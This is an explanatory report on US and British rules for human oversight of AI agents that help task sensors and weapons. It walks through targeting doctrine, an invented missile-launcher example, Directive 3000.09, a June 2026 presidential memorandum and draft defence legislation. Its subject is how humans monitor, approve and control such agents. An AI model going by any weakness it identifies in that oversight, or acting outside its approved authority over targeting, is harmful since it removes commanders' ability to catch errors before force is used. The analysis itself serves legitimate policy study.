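# Military doctrine and human oversight for AI agents that task forces

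## How military tasking works and what an AI agent changes

Military tasking means assigning a job to a sensor, a unit or a weapon, with a time, a priority and limits on how to carry it out. A drone crew might be told to watch a bridge from midnight until four, or a rocket battery to be ready to fire on an airfield at dawn. Staffs of officers and analysts have long produced these assignments by hand, working from a commander's general purpose down to orders that name particular aircraft and places. Armed forces are now starting to pass parts of that work to AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sub-tasks, sources and tools. In June 2026 the US military launched Agent Network, a programme of agents that scan military systems and offer commanders options. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported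 the same month on how fast such tools are meant to work.

Doctrine is the set of principles a force publishes and teaches about how it operates and who decides what. Most of it assumes that the staff are people. A force can field an agent (give it to units for operational use) and update its doctrine later, or it can wait until it has settled who is accountable for the agent's choices. The wiser course depends largely on what the agent takes over.

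### From intent to order

A task begins with the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. Subordinates are supposed to act on the intent when their instructions no longer fit the situation. The US Army calls this "mission command", and *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes intent as the guardrail within which junior leaders decide for themselves. The staff follows a set routine to turn a mission into an order. It receives the mission from the headquarters above, analyses it, develops several courses of action (complete options for carrying the mission out), compares them, and writes orders for the one the commander picks. Each headquarters receives a great deal of reporting from below but sends down only essential tasks and instructions.

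Targeting is the part of the work that deals with the enemy's forces and assets. The fullest public account of the US procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), since superseded by a newer edition. It defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching each to a suitable response, which need not be a weapon. The procedure has six phases, which can overlap. In the table, the joint force commander is the officer in charge of the whole operation, and component commanders lead its air, land and maritime parts.

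| Phase | Work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Set priorities, criteria for urgent targets and standards of identification | Joint force commander |
| 2. Target development | Study the enemy's systems, build a folder on each target, check it against law and rules | Joint force commander, or a delegate, validates targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match weapons or other means to targets; estimate harm to civilians | Component staffs recommend; the most sensitive targets go to the Secretary of Defense or the President |
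| 4. Decision and force assignment | Pair forces and sensors with targets; issue tasking orders | Joint force commander, or a delegate, approves, amends or rejects the prioritised target list |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Plan in detail, confirm that the target is still valid, act | Component commanders and the units they authorise |
| 6. Combat assessment | Judge the result; recommend a further attack or none | Commanders, advised by their staffs |

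In phase 3, specialists already use computer models of blast and damage to estimate civilian casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nonetheless rule out deciding on a strike that may harm civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". That rule predates AI agents in targeting but is directly relevant to them.

Militaries also task sensors. Intelligence staffs turn the commander's questions into a ranked list of collection requirements, and collection managers then assign drones, satellites and listening posts to meet them. Demand for these assets has generally exceeded supply, so tasking a sensor usually means leaving something else unwatched.

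According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, an air tasking order normally covers 24 hours of flying, and staffs usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing it. About five orders are therefore in progress at once, from the one being assessed to the one for which planners are still setting objectives. Once the joint force commander has approved the missions, the air component commander delegates to the crews the authority to engage planned targets.

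A target that turns up too late for this calendar goes through "dynamic targeting", a compressed procedure of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain.

In the find step, staff detect something and decide whether it might be a target, often by giving sensors new tasks. In the fix step, they confirm what it is and exactly where, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In the track step, they follow it, and if they lose it they normally have to fix it again. Most of the decisions come in the target step. Operations staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Other specialists work out options and estimate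 the damage, and someone with the authority approves one of the options. The order is then sent and carried out in the engage step, and staff find out what happened in the assess step.

The whole sequence may have to be completed in minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the same general standard of diligence for dynamic targets but accept that staff may know less about them before a strike. Only the joint force commander may designate a "time-sensitive target", one so dangerous or valuable that it justifies extra risk. Authority to engage that target can then rest with whichever lower command post has the best information. Army brigades and divisions use a different sequence (decide, detect, deliver, assess), and the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* finds that doctrine on AI's place in that method is still underdeveloped.

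### Doctrine, and the other rules around it

Several kinds of rule govern these steps, and they differ in who can change them and how fast.

| Rule | Who issues it (US) | How binding | Usual pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Joint Chiefs of Staff; each service for its own forces | Authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances | Years |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | Services and joint centres | Working methods that units adapt to the situation | Usually faster than doctrine |
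| Policy | President, Secretary of Defense and their departments | Binding within the department; the issuer can amend or waive it | Weeks to years |
| Law | States, by treaty and custom; Congress | Binding on every commander; no commander can waive it | Often decades |
| Rules of engagement | President and Secretary of Defense; commanders add to them within limits | Orders | Hours or days, if an operation requires it |

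Targeting doctrine changes slowly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) replaced an edition of April 2007 and was itself replaced in 2018, so each edition stood for more than five years. Forces can issue other guidance without waiting for a new edition. In March 2002, two months after an earlier edition appeared, U.S. Joint Forces Command (2002) issued a handbook on engaging fleeting targets and stated that it was not doctrine. TTPs regularly serve a similar purpose. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA, 2024) maintains 29 sets of them shared between the services, with the stated purpose of filling gaps in existing methods.

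Policy can change with one official's signature, but treaty law takes much longer. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. States opened formal discussions on autonomous weapons in 2013 and still had no binding agreement by July 2026. Rules of engagement apply law and policy to a particular operation. They are often stricter than the law, so they can forbid a lawful strike.

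*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revised edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Under the older procedures, a human operator starts each action, while the new edition envisages systems in which AI starts some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check which steps AI would start, a detail that matters a great deal for AI agents.

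US planners also use a checklist, DOTMLPF-P, for what a new capability needs before units can rely on it: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy. A working agent covers only materiel, which means equipment, including software. Someone still has to decide which staff section runs it, teach officers when to distrust it, and say in doctrine what it may start without approval. The order of the acronym does not mean that doctrine has to be written first.

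### What makes software an agent

The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* defines agentic AI as AI that can work through a series of tasks on its own to achieve a complex objective. An agent receives a goal, takes a step, checks the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it reaches the goal or a limit stops it. By contrast, a fixed-rule alert only sounds when a condition that someone wrote in advance is met, such as radar showing a vehicle longer than twelve metres inside a marked area. A single-answer chatbot replies to a question about enemy launchers and then waits for the next question; the person decides what to ask and what to do with the reply.

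Most agents of this kind have four parts. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the situation and proposes the next step. Memory holds the goal, the standing guidance and a record of what the agent has done and found. Tools connect the agent to other systems. One tool might search an imagery archive, and another might run a damage estimate or send a drone a new task. Orchestration is the program that runs the cycle of steps, passes results between the parts (or between several agents) and enforces limits, such as which tools need a person's approval.

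For tasking, an agent's tools and orchestration matter at least as much as how capable the model is. An agent that can only search and draft is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or proposes decisions but does not itself release a weapon. If the same agent also has a tool that redirects drones, it still releases no weapon, but it can change what the force is able to see before any commander has read a proposal.

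The Belfer Center article, by two military fellows, proposes uses beyond search and drafting. It suggests that agents could help rank the joint target list as conditions change and write the orders that follow a commander's choice, saving hundreds of staff hours in each planning cycle. The article is arguing for experiments and reports no trial to support that figure. Large savings are at least plausible. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recounts that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported platform for battle management and targeting, let a team of 20 do work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

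### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security roughly equates the first with what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that in-the-loop control provides legal clarity and helps contain escalation, while on-the-loop control allows speed under supervision. Annett adds a third arrangement, "near the loop", in which people keep shaping how the system frames a problem and where its thresholds lie. Annett wants commanders to move between the three as the tempo and risk change.

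Terms such as "on the loop" describe how people oversee a weapon more than the weapon itself. Anduril, a US defence company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement. The drone's hardware would support either arrangement.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" came into use for weapons, where there is one obvious act to approve or stop. An agent that handles tasking acts many times before anyone fires a weapon, and Just Security finds it unclear where such systems fall in the Pentagon's categories. A person can easily be in the loop for one of the agent's steps, on the loop for another and not involved in a third.

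### An invented example: the missile launcher

Suppose an enemy truck-mounted launcher fires a missile at a port at 02:00 and drives off. The joint force commander has already designated such launchers as time-sensitive targets. At 02:40 a watch officer tells an AI agent to find the launcher and propose options before it moves again. The agent can read intelligence reports, redirect one drone and draft a strike proposal, but it cannot send a firing order.

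The agent first works out where to look. A truck averaging 30 kilometres an hour could have covered 20 kilometres of road in 40 minutes, and within that distance the agent picks two likely hiding places, a sawmill and a quarry. Intelligence analysts used to make this choice. The agent's selection also leaves out other places, such as a road tunnel missing from its map data.

The agent then needs a camera, and the nearest drone is watching a bridge for an army brigade. The commander's guidance ranks launchers above bridges, so the agent sends the drone to the sawmill, twelve minutes away. A collection manager used to decide this with the operations staff, and might have called the brigade and learned that its troops were about to cross. Here a human is on the loop, because the watch officer gets a notice and can cancel the move, but the officer may not know about the crossing either.

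Meanwhile the reports conflict. A satellite image shows a long vehicle under trees at the sawmill, an intercepted radio signal suggests the quarry, and an informant says the launcher has already crossed the river. Allowing for the age and past reliability of each source, the agent puts the chance of the sawmill at 40 per cent. Then the drone arrives and its infrared camera shows a heavy vehicle with a hot engine. The agent assumes that it would see such a picture 90 per cent of the time if the launcher were there and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

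(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75.

The agent now also decides which report to believe, which used to be an analyst's job. Much of that judgement is in the 20 per cent assumption, where it is easy to miss. Sawmills attract heavy lorries, and if timber crews work there at night, the right figure might be 45 per cent, which would lower the answer to 57 per cent. A human is in or on the loop at this point only if the screen shows the assumption and someone has time to question it.

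Next the agent treats 75 per cent as enough to call the vehicle identified, though the commander's guidance may never have expressed identification as a percentage. It checks the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, finds a house 300 metres away and estimates the risk to the people in it. Under the older procedure, operations staff would validate the target, trained and certified specialists would normally estimate the damage, and a military lawyer would advise.

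Last, the agent chooses which options the commander will see. It estimates that the launcher will leave at 03:10. Rocket artillery can hit the sawmill by 03:02 and an aircraft on alert by 03:20, so it recommends the rockets and lists the aircraft as a fallback. It omits a third option, keeping the drone overhead and waiting, because the guidance is to strike launchers quickly, though ten more minutes of watching might have shown men loading timber. The agent now draws up the short list that targeting staff and operations officers used to prepare, and it also sets the deadline.

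The proposal reaches the commander at 02:55, who can approve it, refuse it or ask for more. No rocket flies without approval, so a human is in the loop for the strike. If the force also changed this step to have a human on the loop, the order would go to the battery unless someone stopped it in time.

People also shaped the earlier steps. Weeks before, without this sawmill or brigade in mind, they wrote the guidance, chose the agent's tools and allowed it to move a drone without asking. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, draws the critical distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This agent falls on the supporting side because a commander makes the final decision. But the agent has already decided where to look, what to stop watching, which report to trust, when the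 evidence was good enough and which options to show. The commander has about seven minutes, less the rockets' preparation and flight time, to notice any mistake in those decisions.

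## What US rules require before fielding and in use

By the time the commander in the launcher example sees a proposal, the agent has already made at least five choices. US rules on human judgement mostly concern a later point, when a weapon selects and engages a target. Their main source is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest publicly known edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to verify that adequate doctrine exists before units receive certain weapons. This requirement covers a fairly small class of weapons and almost certainly doesn't apply to an agent that only proposes tasks.

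### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

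The semi-autonomous category is broad. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over target selection. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to their targets after launch, but only if the crew relies on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile fired carelessly into an area full of other vehicles might not meet the definition.

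So doctrine and TTPs can help decide which category a weapon belongs to. Just Security similarly finds that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. The directive requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, to get new approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it out of its approved category.

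### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them whenever they use force. The 2023 revision did not change the rule's wording. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, commented that a change would have been very significant, because the phrase had been a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

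The requirement for "appropriate" human judgement is a rule about design, and it does not mean that a human must be in the loop. The same directive allows weapons that select targets with nobody intervening. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then let the weapon run. The directive's glossary does not define how much judgement is "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's environment. This reasoning has some merit, since a ship under attack by a dozen missiles has no time for a person to approve each shot, while a crew watching a parked lorry usually does.

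Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the sentence recognises the value of human judgement, but considers the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. It would indeed be hard to fail a weapon on the phrase alone. The directive does, however, place more definite requirements beneath it, and an examiner could check most of these:

- The weapon completes an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it breaks off or gets more input from the operator.
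- Its display makes clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
- Trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Relevant staff can understand, audit and explain its technology and data sources.

People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

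A change of wording in 2023 made these requirements easier to satisfy. The older edition, as amended by the Department of Defense (2017), required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons met the standards set for them. The 2023 edition requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so, which is more realistic about what tests can establish. A Department of Defense official described the revision as a whole as "a clarification, not a major change".

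### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

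Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that engage only materiel (equipment, not people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel
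- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance to disable an engine's electronics

The word "intended" in the first exemption affects which weapons need the review. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs it even if crews normally use the semi-autonomous one. The exemption apparently does cover a weapon whose hardware could support an autonomous mode, as long as its service does not intend to use it that way.

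The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. A provision in AGORA, an archive of laws and bills on AI, amends Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, to require notice of such waivers.

The review has left so little public record that it is difficult to judge how well it works. By 2019, no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or every such weapon had received a waiver. The number of reviews may also have stayed low because, according to Lawfare, the review's scope and purpose were unclear even inside the Pentagon, and some leaders treated it as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. If so, the review may have had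 more effect on what the services chose to propose than on any weapon that reached the three officials.

### Where doctrine is a formal gate

Before fielding, the officials must verify seven things, two of which concern doctrine. First, they must find that "adequate training, TTPs, and doctrine are available", that these are periodically reviewed, and that operators and commanders use them to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Second, the service must have demonstrated that the weapon's capabilities, displays, doctrine, TTPs and training together allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. If the review does not end in approval, the directive's flow chart leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

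This is a full doctrinal gate, but it applies only to autonomous weapons that fit none of the exemptions. For other weapons, the directive imposes a weaker duty that training, doctrine and TTPs "will be established", in wording almost unchanged from the 2012 edition. The services must develop them, review them periodically and certify that operators have been trained in them. The directive sets no deadline for the doctrine itself and does not require a senior panel to check it before the weapon goes to units.

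| System | Senior review | What the directive requires on doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exemptions | Before formal development and again before fielding | Three senior officials verify before fielding that adequate doctrine, TTPs and training are available and in use |
| Exempt autonomous weapon (defensive or non-lethal) | None | The service establishes doctrine, TTPs and training, with no panel to check them |
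| Semi-autonomous weapon | None | The same general duty |
| System that is not a weapon system | None | Nothing |

Even in the first row, a service can build a weapon, test it and take it on exercises while the doctrine is still a draft. In the review before formal development, officials look at the design, the concept of employment and the plans for testing, but no criterion covers doctrine. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments, though it includes the operational use of a prototype. Finishing the doctrine after testing seems sensible, since it is hard to write good doctrine for a weapon that nobody has tried.

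"Adequate" has no definition either. The wording does not require a new joint publication, which could take years, so a service's own manual for the weapon might well be enough. The waiver weakens the review further because it covers all the criteria, including the two on doctrine. It does not cover the general duty, so a weapon that the Pentagon rushes out under a waiver must still have doctrine, but no senior official has to confirm that it does.

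### The launcher agent under the directive

The launcher agent can redirect a drone and propose a strike, but it cannot send a firing order. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which on a natural reading covers the agent. A separate exclusion for unarmed platforms covers the drone if it carries no weapons. The 2023 revision added the first exclusion to a list that had ended with unexploded ordnance. The older edition was also about weapons, so it probably didn't apply to the agent either, but the revision removed most of the doubt.

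The rockets, however, come under the directive if they are guided, most likely as semi-autonomous weapons, because they go to a target that a person has selected. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. In the example, the agent picked out the vehicle at the sawmill and the commander had about seven minutes to approve or refuse, so it is less obvious what the commander did to select it. Approval almost certainly counts as selection, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows it to cue targets to an operator who still makes the decision. But a commander who approves every proposal without reading it would meet that definition just as well as one who questions each proposal.

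Fairly small changes to the system would change the answer. If the Army built the same software into the rocket battery's fire-control system, the agent would be part of a weapon system. The directive lists cueing and ranking targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. The requirements on displays, auditing, testing and doctrine would apply, but the senior review would not.

If the Army connected the agent to an uncrewed rocket launcher and let each firing order go through unless somebody stopped it, the combined system would select and engage targets by itself under supervision. No exemption would fit, because hunting a missile truck 20 kilometres inland is not defending a base or a vessel against incoming attack. The three officials would therefore have to verify the doctrine before fielding. The system would be harder to classify if the agent sent the order automatically but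 a crew still fired the rockets, because a person would act at the last step but might not know how the target had come up.

The directive's rules for weapons do not cover the standalone agent. If they did, staff would need to be able to audit its data and reasoning, which should include the 20 per cent assumption about the sawmill and the tunnel missing from the map. The display would also have to make clear that the agent moves drones without asking. Agent Network also appears to fall outside these rules as long as its agents offer options and release no weapons.

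Other rules still apply to such an agent. Under joint targeting doctrine, the joint force commander or a delegate validates targets, whatever software drew up the list. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, refer to AI capabilities in general. They call for appropriate judgement and care from personnel, methods that staff can audit, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These demands are reasonable for a tasking agent, but the principles name no official who must confirm that the agent meets them before units receive it.

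### The case for updating the definitions

People who follow the directive closely have mostly called for fixing it rather than starting over. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said a broad rewrite was unnecessary but criticized the use of terms that no policy defined, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", which a 2021 memorandum used for the systems covered by the ethical principles. Just Security takes a similar view of the update now due and has two main concerns.

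The first is the "specific target group", which a semi-autonomous weapon may engage once an operator has selected it. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is liable if the swarm does so and strikes something unlawfully.

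The second concern is agents. Scale AI, a US company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders at every level. Just Security notes that AI in the war in Iran already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon is fired. In future, much of the autonomy may lie in the network that connects weapons rather than in any one weapon. A policy based on individual weapons would then not cover a growing share of the decisions that lead to a strike.

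There is a fair case against simply widening the definitions. A rule that covered all software with some influence on a strike would include map viewers and weather forecasts, and three senior officials could not review all of it. If some Pentagon leaders already saw the existing review as a barrier, they would see a wider one as a bigger barrier. Drafting by an agent arguably needs no special rule either, but only if people still put its proposals through the same checks as a major's. In the launcher example, the agent had itself taken over several of those checks, including identifying the vehicle and estimating the risk to the house nearby.

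A narrower amendment that bases requirements on what an agent may do without human approval seems more workable. An agent that only searches and drafts could stay outside the directive. One that can redirect sensors, or rule out options before a commander sees them, would need an audit trail, trained users and some agreed doctrine. The senior review could still apply only to weapons.

### The presidential order of June 2026

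The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon an occasion to make such changes. It set a 90-day deadline, 3 September, for updating Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the deadline put the relatively obscure directive at the centre of an argument in Washington. No new edition was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

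The order generally favours speed, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calling for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update of the directive could pose to US troops and allies. Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to limit those risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement. The order leaves these possibilities open because its instruction on the directive does not specify which safeguards have to stay.

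The order's human oversight requirements have a broader scope than the directive's because they apply to all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including planning agents, whether or not they are called weapons. All such AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

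This modest standard resembles having a human on the loop and does not require anyone to approve an agent's action beforehand. The watch officer's power to cancel the drone's move would probably satisfy it, even though the officer did not know about the brigade's crossing.

The order also keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but only for the obligations in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. That sentence does not cover targeting or the law of war, where commanders' duties come from other rules. The order does not mention doctrine or human judgement over the use of force.

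Another clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The power to intervene therefore belongs to the government, and a supplier that objected to how its model was used could not switch it off.

Much depends on documents the order calls for. Within 90 days, officials were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to submit standard methods for testing such AI and set up a training curriculum for its users. The governance policy could close the gap for tasking agents without a change to the directive. It could also replace President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which the order cancels, according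 to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

An annual review should help the directive keep up with the technology better than it did between 2012 and 2023. It also gives each year's leadership an opportunity to loosen the rules, and it widens the difference in pace between policy and joint targeting doctrine.

### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress could write some of these rules into law so that the Pentagon could not revise them on its own. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy, for the 2027 fiscal year. The draft includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

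The fullest public description is the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is not hostile to the technology. It largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. It would keep the standard of appropriate human judgment and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then gives the standard more content than the directive does. Systems would have to:

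- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that permits manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The record-keeping requirement would matter most for an agent like the one in the launcher example. Investigators could see afterwards that it had put the chance of a false picture at 20 per cent and had left out the option of waiting. The records would help the commander at 02:55 only if the display also showed them in a form that a person could absorb in a few minutes.

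The committee also wants an incident repository with data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be especially informative for tasking agents. If an agent sends a drone to the wrong place and someone corrects the error in time, there is no strike or casualty, so there is little reason for anyone to investigate.

The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. If the law kept the current conditions for fielding, adequate doctrine would become a legal requirement for the weapons the review covers. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt. It is doubtful that the office could do this, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

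It is unclear how far the framework would apply beyond weapons. It addresses military AI as well as autonomous weapons, which seems broad enough to include an agent that tasks forces, but several of its requirements seem written for weapons. The answer would depend on the legal definition of a covered system. The same draft calls for a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose duties would include doctrine. Hegseth proposed a similar Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, as Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

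### The rival bills

Most of the committee's text comes from a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee, and its Republican majority accepted the language into the base text of the draft. The committee also took large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly aims to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

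The bills differ most clearly on nuclear weapons and on surveillance. The committee's text would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which members of both parties had sought in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The committee left that ban out, so under its text an agent could still help choose and rank nuclear targets, as long as it had no part in the decision to launch.

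The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, which include separate bills by Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the steps in the Senate but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

### The negotiated defence act

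None of this was law as of 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that day, based on the bill it had reported in June and the version the House had passed on 22 July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each published a version that day and that the two still differed. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), did not yet have a bill number.

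It is therefore still unclear which of the committee's rules on human judgement will survive. The first two titles of the House text, on procurement and on research and testing, have no section headings on human judgement or the review of autonomous weapons. They do have headings on operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, an alternative route for testing certain programmes, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. This absence is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the framework, because such rules could as easily be in a later title on general policy.

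The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to write strong safeguards into the act. Unless it does, the doctrinal check before fielding will still rest on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite and the deputy secretary can waive.

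## What other states and international bodies require

Britain and Australia regulate military AI as a whole, so their rules cover agents that only plan, which the US directive does not. Neither country requires its military to finish doctrine before fielding such an agent.

### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to all ministry staff who develop, buy or use AI. It explicitly covers decision-support tools that develop courses of action or allocate tasks, and the agent in the launcher example does both.

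Project teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact. The rating determines who has to approve the use.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

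The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". That is normal in risk management, but it is awkward for an agent whose main safeguard is a human check. A team might rate the launcher agent as moderate because a commander reviews its proposals, even though the commander cannot see most of the choices behind them. Outsiders cannot tell how the ministry would rate such an agent because the risk assessment toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936. That part is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory.

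Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When an agent passes from its developers to an operational command, the receiving command's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have appointed one and says these officers do not test, certify or deploy systems. People closer to each project manage most of the risks and pass the more serious ones upwards. The ministry said its progress was at "a formative stage".

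The British standard is "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, it does not specify how much involvement is required. But teams must set out, for every agreed context of use, where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. They must also analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI, so that there is no gap in accountability. In the launcher example, the team would have to record that the agent moves drones without human approval, and might then notice that no one is responsible for checking the 20 per cent assumption.

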